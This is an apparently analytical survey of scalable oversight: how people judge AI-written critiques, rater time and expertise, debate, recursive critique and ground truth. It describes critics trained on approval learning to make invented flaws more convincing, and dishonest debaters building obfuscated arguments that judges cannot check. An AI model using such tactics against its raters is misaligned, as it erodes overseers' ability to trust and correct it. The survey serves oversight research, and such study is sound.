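The 471-word prompt made every model catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Claude and Gemini caught at least as many errors with the longest prompt as with the medium one and raised far fewer false alarms, so catching more errors doesn't always mean raising more false alarms. This improvement didn't carry over to machine learning papers, where the longest prompt produced false-positive rates of 11.5% to 22.7%.

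A false-positive rate can also rise when a critic invents fewer flaws. On machine learning papers, switching GPT-5.5 from the shortest prompt to the longest reduced its false positives from 12 to 9. But its total claims fell from 131 to 69, so its rate rose from about 9% to 13%. A critic could also lower its rate by adding safe complaints about typos while inventing just as many flaws.

### Critics trained to win approval

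When developers train a critic on human ratings, it gets rewarded for whatever raters approve. The approval formula shows how it can improve its score. It can be rewritten as

observed approval = f + q(s − f).

For critic A, raising accuracy (q) by one point adds 0.6 points of approval, three times the 0.2 points gained by making its inventions one point more convincing (f). For critic B, either change adds 0.3 points. The more convincing a critic's inventions already are, the less approval it gains by replacing them with real flaws, and it gains none if f reaches s.

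A critic that is scored on each criticism can raise its expected score by adding convincing invented flaws once it has run out of real ones. Suppose it gains one point for each criticism that raters accept and loses c points for each one they reject. If raters accept a fraction f of invented flaws, each invented flaw adds f − c(1 − f) points on average. With no penalty, inventing flaws raises the expected score as long as raters accept any of them. With a penalty of one point, it does so only if raters accept more than half.

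Training can make a critic more accurate and its remaining inventions more convincing at the same time. Suppose that out of 100 criticisms, 60 are real, 20 are obviously false and 20 are false but convincing. Raters accept 90% of the real ones, 10% of the obviously false ones and 80% of the convincing ones. They approve 72 criticisms in total, and f is 45%. Training then teaches the critic to drop the obviously false ones:

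| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms | 100 | 80 |
| Real ones (q) | 60% | 75% |
| Invented ones that raters accept (f) | 45% | 80% |
| Observed approval | 72% | 87.5% |

The critic has improved, but raters now accept most of the flaws it still invents. If a developer measured f (the share of invented flaws that raters accept) before training and used that value in the Rogan-Gladen correction afterwards, they would estimate that 94% of the criticisms were real, when only 75% are. Researchers therefore need to measure f again whenever they retrain the critic.

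Contractors found far fewer invented bugs in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's. The simpler explanation is that CriticGPT invented fewer, but its inventions may instead have been harder to recognise. Ratings from the same pool of contractors can't distinguish between these explanations. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make the labels worse for training.

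Using a second model to check the critic doesn't necessarily solve this. Shao and colleagues trained such a model on experts' scores of critiques, so it could also learn the experts' mistakes.

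## Time limits, expertise and task difficulty

A rater may accept an invented flaw because they lack the time to check it, don't know the subject, or face a claim that nobody could easily check. If a critique claims that a program crashes on lists of more than 1,000 items, anyone who can run the program can test this, but a rater with two minutes left may not bother. More time would help in that case. If the critique claims that a library function gives wrong results when two parts of a program call it at once, a rater who doesn't know the library may be unable to tell even with an hour to spare, but a better-informed rater would help. If it claims that an attacker could eventually break a new encryption scheme, specialists might need months to settle the question, so neither more time nor a better-informed rater is likely to settle it.

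Real critiques contain similar cases. Kim and colleagues found that three weaknesses account for most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms: a limited grasp of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files, and making too much of minor issues. A scientist from another subfield could easily accept a false criticism of a standard method. A rater can easily reject a criticism that overlooks something in a supplementary file after finding the relevant passage, but finding it takes time, and one paper came with 129 such files. Whether a reviewer has made too much of an issue is partly a matter of opinion, so more time or expertise may not settle it. The list comes from the scientists' comments, so it leaves out any errors they didn't notice.

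### How raters can agree while accuracy falls

Raters who have too little time can disagree at random or make the same errors, depending on how they judge the criticisms they don't check. Suppose 80% of a critic's criticisms are right and two raters each have time to check a random share t of them. They correctly judge the ones they check. If they toss a coin for the rest, their accuracy is (1 + t)/2 and they agree (1 + t²)/2 of the time. If they accept the rest as right, their accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2t and they agree 0.8 + 0.2(t² + (1 − t)²) of the time.

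| Share that each rater checks | Accuracy if they guess the rest | Agreement if they guess | Accuracy if they accept the rest | Agreement if they accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

When raters guess about criticisms they haven't checked, agreement falls along with accuracy, so a researcher can see that something is wrong. If they accept those criticisms instead, agreement falls to 90% as they check fewer, then climbs back to 100% when they check none. A researcher who looked only at agreement would think the raters had improved when they went from checking half the criticisms to checking a fifth.

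Lack of knowledge can also either lower or raise agreement between raters. If one rater knows a library and the other doesn't, they will disagree on some false claims about it. If neither has used it, they may both accept the same false claim without realising there is anything to check. Raters from the same pool are more likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, so their ignorance will tend to produce shared errors.

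For claims that are hard for anyone to verify, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. If a check passes 10% of false claims and raters make a mistake in 15% of checks, at most 25% of false claims get through. More time or training can reduce the raters' mistakes, but lowering the 10% requires a better check. Raters who all use the same weak check will tend to pass the same false claims.

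If raters realise they can't settle a claim, some may accept it and others may reject it out of caution. Kim and colleagues' instruction to reject a criticism at the slightest doubt would make such raters agree more, even though they would know no more than before.

### Twenty minutes to choose between two programs

McAleese and colleagues measured how contractors' accuracy changes with difficulty on competition-style programming problems, where automatic tests show whether a program works. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so they had it write many programs for each until one passed the tests and one failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to say which of the two was correct, without running any code. McAleese and colleagues compared the contractors' accuracy with and without a model's critiques of both programs.

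Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The contractors' accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues' chart shows a small benefit from the critiques, but it was not statistically significant.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts on average to produce a correct program, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. It was also an early version that lacked the search CriticGPT later used to choose the best of 28 critiques. It failed to spot the bugs in these programs, so its critiques gave contractors little help.

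The critiques of correct programs may have made things worse. A critic that looks for flaws in a correct program may invent some. The contractor must then work out which of two critical reviews is wrong, and that is hard without running the code.

This result is from 2024 and may not hold for stronger critics. McAleese and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable critic could help, because contractors did so badly on the hardest problems that they had plenty of room to improve. Newer critics can do some of the checking themselves. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers could run a paper's code, and one reported that a calculation failed on a particular kind of input. If a critic provides an input on which a program fails, a contractor can sometimes confirm the bug by tracing the program by hand. However, stronger models can also write wrong programs that are harder to tell from correct ones,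 so better critics won't necessarily make the choice easier.

The experiment mixes all three causes of error. The contractors had little time, couldn't run the code, may not have known the techniques that competition programmers use, and faced hard problems. In the bug-finding task, where they could run the code, they took a median of 50 minutes to review one program, so 20 minutes for two difficult programs was probably tight. But everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how many more they would have got right with an hour.

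Accuracy alone also can't show whether the contractors made random mistakes or all made the same ones. More contractors would help if the mistakes were random, because a majority vote would usually be right. But a vote would be no better than one contractor's judgment if they all mistook the same failing programs for correct ones.

### Judging against the clock

Few experiments seem to randomly vary how long people have to judge critiques, so the evidence on time limits comes mostly from other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images with a 10-second countdown.

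Without AI, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which could easily be chance. Even the larger increase is weak evidence, because it was only just significant on a one-sided test for worse performance.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts who were right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. They called an estimate right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Experts switched from right to wrong in 38 of 560 estimates with AI (7%). The rate was the same with and without the countdown, with 19 cases in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

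The 7% is hard to interpret as a rate of false acceptance. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice.

The clearest effect of the countdown was that experts relied more on the AI. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. With reliance w, an expert who would say I alone and gets the advice A ends up at

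(1 − w)I + wA.

Suppose the right answer is 40%, two experts working alone would say 30% and 50%, and the AI says 60%. After seeing the AI's answer, the experts say 44.4% and 54.8% without the countdown, or 46.2% and 55.4% with it. The advice narrows the gap between them from 20 points to 10.4, and adding the countdown narrows it to 9.2. But averaging their answers no longer cancels their errors. Their average was exactly right when they worked alone, and it is now 9.6 points too high without the countdown and 10.8 points too high with it.

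Raters in a hurry may similarly rely more on a critique, but this isn't certain. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that people relied less on automation under time pressure. They add that pathologists are usually rushed by the number of cases they have, not by a countdown. Checking an argument also differs from making a quick visual estimate, and a rater may be unable to finish checking one in ten seconds.

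More time doesn't always help either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money for mistakes spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but overall they were less accurate and used the advice less well. Time pressure also slightly lowered accuracy and made people use the advice less appropriately.

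### Experience and relevant knowledge

Years of experience made little difference in a code review experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Twenty-nine developers with 3 to 35 years of programming experience reviewed small programs with planted issues, such as logic bugs and duplicated code. They worked alone, started from a GPT-4 review, or started from a review that listed every planted issue and that they believed an AI had written.

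In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, ten more years of experience multiplied the odds of finding a planted issue by about 0.84, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.30, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm. But developers' confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for every ten years of experience. Giving more weight to confident raters might therefore favour the more experienced ones without making the judgments more accurate.

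The program mattered much more. The odds of finding an issue in a set of text-processing functions, one of the longest programs, were about an eighth of those for a short program that draws mazes. The odds also depend on which issues the researchers planted in each program, so length may not explain the difference.

Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, so their result is weak evidence about work that needs special knowledge, such as reviewing code that uses unfamiliar libraries, as CriticGPT's contractors did. Someone with 30 years of experience may know less about a library than someone who started using it last month. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that developers generally preferred reviews led by AI, but that this depended on how well they knew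 the code base and how serious the change was. Their preferences don't show which kind of review made them more accurate.

The more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. The difference between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the reliance scale, three times the effect of the countdown. But only two of the 28 had under 5 years, and relying less on AI helps only when the AI is wrong.

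Tufano and colleagues also found that AI reviews made developers' reviews more alike without helping them find more issues. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers reported a median of 50% whether they started from these reviews or worked alone. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews kept an average of 89% of its comments and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Across 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

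AI critics have improved since 2024, so an AI review today would probably include more of the planted issues. But developers could still overlook any it leaves out. In one program, a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16, and GPT-4's review didn't mention it. If several developers start from that review and look mainly at the lines it discusses, they may all miss the bug and agree that the rest of the program is fine.

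### Persuasive advice from one side

A critique gives a rater one side of an argument. Researchers study a similar situation called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is often wrong. A judge with little knowledge of the subject must rely mainly on the strength of the adviser's case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Judges who all hear the same convincing argument for a wrong answer err in the same direction.

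*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard a single AI adviser went from 61.4% accuracy to 60.0%, while those who heard two AIs debate went from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among judges with mainstream beliefs whose adviser disagreed with them. Many of these judges apparently didn't know enough to answer the adviser's arguments.

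*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a similar pattern in another experiment with human judges. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started about 10 points lower, but it also finished about 9 points higher.

Fact-checkers can have the same trouble when an explanation makes an AI's wrong verdict more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters only search results or a debate didn't affect their accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored what they were shown.

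An ordinary critique is less one-sided than consultancy in that the rater can usually look at the work itself. But a rater who can't understand the work, or has no time to read it, is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

### What careful judgment costs

Careful ratings take a lot of expert time. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, or about 4.3 hours each. Each assessment covered all the reviews of one paper. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms, 908 of them twice, so each of the 3,868 ratings took about 7 minutes, including the time to read the paper. An appendix gives a lower figure of about three hours per paper, which would be 5 minutes per rating. The scientists had at least a month for each paper, so they could fit this around other work.

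Checking a single short review would take more time per criticism. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and the scientists rated about 35 criticisms per assessment. If reading took an hour, the other 3.3 hours left 5 to 6 minutes for each criticism. Reading the same paper and checking one AI review with four criticisms would take a scientist about 82 minutes, or 20 minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking one such review for each of the 22,977 papers in AAAI-26's AI review programme would take about 31,000 hours, or 16 people working full time for a year.

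Checking critiques of code is also slow. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers took a median of 37 minutes to review a program alone, 42 minutes when they started from GPT-4's review and 50 minutes when they started from the complete review. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings, but there was no sign that an AI review saved time. Developers still had to read and check every comment, even when all of them were correct.

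AI review can also slow down everyday work at companies. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an AI reviewer available to 238 people across ten projects. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but code changes took longer to get through review.

Careful judgment takes time, so researchers on a fixed budget have to choose between giving each rater more time and hiring more raters. About a quarter of Kim and colleagues' assessments were second ratings of the same papers, which would have taken about 116 hours at the average rate. They needed these to measure agreement, but a second rater adds less to accuracy if both have to rush. Suppose the budget covers either one rater checking every criticism or two raters checking half each, without dividing the work between them. Suppose also that raters accept whatever they don't check. The single rater would catch every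 invented flaw that careful checking can expose. If the two raters each pick half the criticisms at random, a quarter of those flaws will get past both. If both check the easiest half, they will miss every invented flaw in the harder half, even though they agree perfectly.

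## Whether checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw

Raters may be able to judge a critique even when they would never have found the flaw themselves. A contractor who overlooks the altered line in `n_lists` can confirm the bug within a minute after reading a critique that identifies the line. Saunders and colleagues argue for training critics partly because verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They write that using AI to help people evaluate work depends on the help being easier to judge than the work.

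The argument has three premises:

1. A critique points to a particular place in the work, or to a particular piece of evidence about it.
2. A rater can check the claim about that place without judging the rest of the work.
3. If the claim is false, refuting it takes about as much effort as confirming a true one.

Suppose a program has 1,000 places where something could be wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes about 33 hours. If a critique points to eight of them, checking the critique takes 16 minutes, even if the program is ten times as long. A rater could therefore judge critiques of work that is much too long or difficult to review unaided.

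Even if all three premises hold, they show only that raters can tell whether a critique's criticisms are correct. Raters may still not know whether the critique left out a serious flaw.

### A flaw as a short proof that an answer is bad

Saunders and colleagues support the argument with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. They take the analogy from a 2018 proposal for AI debate by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. A human is like a computer with limited time, and an AI model is like one with unlimited computing power. The question is which problems the human can solve by exchanging messages with the model.

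The class P contains problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. The class NP contains problems where, whenever the answer is yes, a short piece of evidence called a witness lets a computer confirm it quickly. Here the problem is whether an answer is bad, and a critique is the witness. Let V(A, C) be 1 if a human would recognise C as a valid critique of answer A, and 0 otherwise. Then

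A is bad if V(A, C) = 1 for some C,

A is sound if V(A, C) = 0 for every C.

One critique is enough to show that an answer is bad, but there is generally no equally short way to show that an answer is sound. A person would have to rule out every possible critique, and there are about 10^143 strings of just 100 letters and spaces.

Some correct answers are easy to confirm. In one of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks, a model sorted words alphabetically, and a critique could point out two neighbouring words in the wrong order. A rater can also confirm that a list is correct by checking that every word is there and that each neighbouring pair is in order. A rater has no comparable list of checks for confirming that a program works on every possible input.

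The analogy also suggests why developers might ask people to judge critiques instead of answers. Training on people's unaided judgments of answers favours answers in which they find no flaw, while training on their judgments of critiques can favour answers for which even a strong critic can't produce a critique that they accept. In symbols, the model has to produce an answer A such that V(A, C) = 0 for every critique C, which is a harder kind of problem than those in NP. Saunders and colleagues add that people could also judge critiques of critiques. At each level, the human only has to recognise whether the last message is right.

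This depends on V being accurate. Raters sometimes accept invented flaws, and accepting just one is enough for a sound answer to be rejected. If a critic tries 20 invented flaws and raters have an independent 5% chance of accepting each, they will accept at least one 64% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea in 2022, using their model's predictions in place of human verdicts. The model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. It either judged directly whether a summary had flaws, or wrote several critiques of the summary and used the highest predicted helpfulness score among them. Writing more critiques made the second method more accurate, but its accuracy stayed below that of direct judgment and seemed to level off. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks. They also expected critiques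 to be more useful where people's direct judgments are systematically wrong, which this test didn't cover.

### A security hole that nobody knows about

Saunders and colleagues imagine such a case in security, where a common kind of hole exists that nobody has discovered. If people label code as secure or insecure, their labels will miss this hole, and a model trained on those labels won't learn to avoid it. But a critic might still point it out, because a model that predicts people's verdicts on critiques might correctly predict that they could verify this critique.

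For example, a critique might claim that typing a certain string into a website's search box makes the site display other customers' addresses. A rater who has never heard of this kind of attack can type the string and see whether the addresses appear. The rater's verdict would be reliable even though no human could have found the flaw to use as a reference.

The case is hypothetical, and Saunders and colleagues call that part of their discussion highly speculative. The critic would have to find a kind of hole that appeared in none of its training examples and explain it in a way people could check. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise flaws it can't explain, much as a person can tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog without being able to say how. They found no clear sign that the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them was smaller in larger models, though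 their models are now more than four years old.

### Four kinds of criticism

The three premises fit some criticisms much better than others:

| Criticism | Does it point to a place? | Can a rater check it alone? | Can a rater refute a false version cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug shown by running the code | Yes | Yes, if it is clear what the code should do | Yes, with the same run |
| A counterexample to a lemma | Yes | Yes, but not whether the theorem survives | Usually |
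| A missing control in an experiment | No, because it concerns something absent | Only with a search of the paper and knowledge of the field | Yes, if someone can quote the passage that describes the control |
| "Some step in this long proof fails" | No | No | No |

For the altered `n_lists` code, a rater can make two lists and add the number 1 to the first. The result should be `[[1], []]`, but the program displays `[[1], [1]]`. The same test would also show if the critique were wrong. The test doesn't show which line caused the failure, so a critique could be right that there is a bug but wrong about which line causes it.

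Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. Someone testing the claim by hand would find 40 primes in a row before reaching n = 40, which gives 1,681. A critique that gives this case and states that 1,681 is 41 × 41 takes one multiplication to check.

Refuting a false counterexample can take longer than confirming a real one. If the critique claims that n = 39 gives a number that isn't prime, the rater has to show that 1,601 is prime, which takes 12 divisions. The difference is much greater for very large numbers, so it's reasonable to require critiques to supply the factors. A real counterexample also doesn't show how serious the problem is. If the proof uses the lemma only for values of n below 40, the author can add that condition and the theorem still holds.

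Now suppose the critique of an experiment on liquid fertiliser is that no group of plants received the same amount of plain water. The rater has to search the whole paper, including any supplementary files, for such a group. Refuting this criticism if it's false can be easier than confirming it if it's true, because the authors can quote a passage that describes the group, but no passage shows that it's absent. The rater must also decide whether the extra water matters. An expert might know that the soil was already so wet that more water made no difference, but a contractor would probably have to rely on someone else's judgment.

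A mathematician can know that a long proof is wrong without knowing which step fails, for example because the theorem contradicts an established result. But to directly refute a critique that says only that some step fails, a rater would have to check every step, which the critique was supposed to make unnecessary. Raters could require critiques to name the faulty step, but they would then have to reject some that are right.

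### Critiques of critiques

Saunders and colleagues collected early evidence on how long checking takes. Labellers working alone averaged 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 criticisms per summary. Labellers who also saw eight model-written critiques took the same time and found 1.31. This is consistent with the idea that checking takes little time, but it doesn't show that the labellers checked well. In the main experiment, help also increased the number of invalid criticisms. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' code review experiment saved no time, even when they started from a complete list of the planted issues.

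In another trial, Saunders and colleagues had labellers compare answers and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single labeller's accuracy, while the model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether judging critiques is easier than writing them, and whether judging becomes easier still at higher levels of critique. Its 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, taken mainly from Chinese exams.

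At the first stage, participants answered a question and wrote out their reasoning. At the critique stage, a participant compared two of these answers and then answered the original question. At the next stage, a participant saw two critiques along with the original answers, and also answered the question. Wen and colleagues randomly assigned people to the stages and allowed 20 minutes per question at each stage.

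This table gives the percentage of questions participants got right. The last two columns show the accuracy of majority votes that took about as much total work as one critique of critiques, counting the earlier answers and critiques it was based on.

| Questions | Answering | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 82% | 87% |
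| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Puzzles with figures | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 85% |

Accuracy rose at every stage in all five sets. However, people who critiqued critiques had more earlier work to draw on, which comparisons with votes among answers and among critiques account for. Critiquing critiques beat a vote among answers by 4.5 points on average, but beat a vote among critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. Participants got no faster in mathematics, where the stages took 14.6, 14.6 and 15.5 minutes per question. In Chinese reading, the time per question fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

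Wen and colleagues extended two of the sets to a third level, at which participants judged critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose from 91% to 94% in mathematics, a gain of two questions, and from 61% to 67% in English reading.

They then repeated the experiment with material written by two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model that did better than the participants on these harder questions. Human accuracy was:

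| Questions and model | Humans alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

At the third level, accuracy fell in three of the four cases, by one, three and two questions, and rose by five questions in the other. All of these changes could be chance, and together they show no overall gain from the third level. Participants averaged more than 20 minutes per question at several stages. Wen and colleagues had set deadlines for whole batches, so the time limit was loose.

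Much of the improvement over working alone may have come from adopting the AI's answers. The larger model got 63% of its mathematics answers right, so copying them would have produced a far better score than the 44% humans got alone. Participants who read two of its answers scored 69%, which suggests their own judgment added about 5 points.

A more basic limitation is that Wen and colleagues scored only participants' final answers, not whether they had judged the critiques correctly. A participant could misread both critiques, solve the problem unaided and get full marks. Another could choose the answer that looked more careful without finding the error in the other.

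By a rough calculation, the participants could have scored 83% just by choosing between two answers, without ever finding a mistake that both answers share. Suppose that each answer to a mathematics question is right 66% of the time, independently of the other. At least one will then be right 88% of the time. Someone who picks the right one in 87% of the cases where only one is right will score 83%.

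Wen and colleagues tested AI models as judges. On hard questions, one model gave the right answer 56% of the time when one of the two answers it read was right, but only 1% of the time when both were wrong. They don't report this breakdown for humans. In the human experiments with AI-written material, they also left out questions that the model writing the answers always got wrong. Neither AI answer to those questions could have been right, so participants would have had to find the flaw themselves.

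The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people answer exam questions better after reading other people's attempts and comments, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a real flaw from an invented one. To test that, researchers would need to show people critiques whose flaws are already known to be real or invented and score their verdicts.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can narrow a dispute to something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large code change and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second objects to a step that calls a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. A human can then settle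 the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

This works only if the critic can tell which step to dispute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often prevent this. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer in which one or a few steps were false, but neither debater knew which. They call these obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

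To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer. They keep supporting each new claim in the same way until they are either defending something true or relying on so many false but plausible assumptions that they can easily support a false conclusion.

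Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Judges of the physics arguments had no comparable sign that the flaw would be hard to find.

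Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A judge has trouble telling them from obfuscated arguments because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too. If only one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A flaw is easier to catch if the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to fail, checking about 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false step.

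The claim that some step in a long proof fails is a serious problem for someone rating critiques, because an honest critic may have nothing more precise to say about an obfuscated proof, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound one. The critique itself can also be obfuscated. If it names an exact line but gives 200 steps of reasoning for why that line is wrong, knowing the line barely helps.

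Requiring AI models to write out every step doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, a version that humans can check may be far too long for the AI to produce.

### Winning without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the critic's task. In their version of debate, one AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim where the estimator's probability is wrong and say whether it's too high or too low. It splits that claim in turn, and this continues until a human can judge what is left. The prover gains more when the estimator's errors are larger, but only if it named the right direction.

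Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but gives a 0% chance that all ten are true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate will probably be off by only 1 point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator has rejected the argument without finding the false claim.

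Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average without using much more computing power than the prover. The proof works only for small splits, though, because its limit on the estimator's work includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so even the split in the example could be impractical.

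The protocol can also disadvantage honest provers. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities for a sound argument, and each will again be off by only 10 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to stable arguments. Roughly, this means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

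For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For a proof that needs all of its ten steps, ρ is 10, and for one that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. The conclusion of the 1,000-step proof can be certain to be false even if each step has only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

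Long mathematical proofs may therefore be a poor fit for this method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. This is safer than accepting both, but a cautious rater could already reject every argument too long to check. The harder part of Barnes and Christiano's problem was recognising the honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI models could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

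An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it. The corrected result is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments with human judges. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the result as depending on stability assumptions. The theorem also assumes the human judges the last small claim correctly, and the paper leaves systematic human errors to future work.

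## Whether human judgment can be ground truth

Debate, like most ways of judging critiques, ends with a human verdict that researchers treat as correct. They call labels of this sort ground truth. The term covers four kinds of label:

1. A fact fixed by construction. The contractor who altered `n_lists` knows that the list bug exists because they put it there.
2. The result of a test or formal proof. Anyone can run `n_lists` again and see the same output.
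3. An expert consensus, meaning a verdict that several trained people share.
4. One person's considered verdict. Most critique ratings are of this kind. Even in the study by Kim and colleagues, 55 of the 82 papers had only one scientist to rate the criticisms.

For a flaw that the rater could not have found, these labels can establish different things:

| Kind of label | Correctness | Significance | Comprehensiveness |
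|---|---|---|---|
| Fact fixed by construction | Yes, for the planted flaw | Only how serious the planter meant it to be | Only whether the critique includes the planted flaws |
| Test or formal proof | Yes, if the test or formal statement matches the claim | Sometimes, if it shows the damage | A test can't; a formal proof can, for whatever its statement covers |
| Expert consensus | Yes, if the experts can check the claim | Yes, by the standards of their field | No |
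| One person's verdict | Yes, if that person can check the claim and doesn't slip | One informed opinion | No |

Deliberately planting flaws provides ground truth even for flaws that people might miss, because planting a flaw is easier than finding one. A contractor who inserts an error into code knows it is there, but might well have overlooked the same error in somebody else's code. Human verdicts can serve as ground truth only if people can check a flaw once a critique has pointed it out.

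Comprehensiveness is the hardest property to establish. A formal proof that a program always returns a sorted list rules out every critique that claims otherwise, including those not yet written. Experts who find nothing wrong with the program can't rule out an error they missed.

### Criticisms that only AI reviewers made

Kim and colleagues looked for AI criticisms that no human reviewer of the same paper had made. They counted two criticisms as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 26% of the AI criticisms were not similar to any human criticism, with a 95% interval of 16% to 35%.

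The scientists judged 81.8% of these AI-only criticisms correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. That difference could easily be due to chance. They were about equally likely to find the evidence sufficient in both groups. The clearest difference was in significance, where 57.6% of the correct AI-only criticisms got the top mark, compared with 63.5% of the correct ones that a human had also made.

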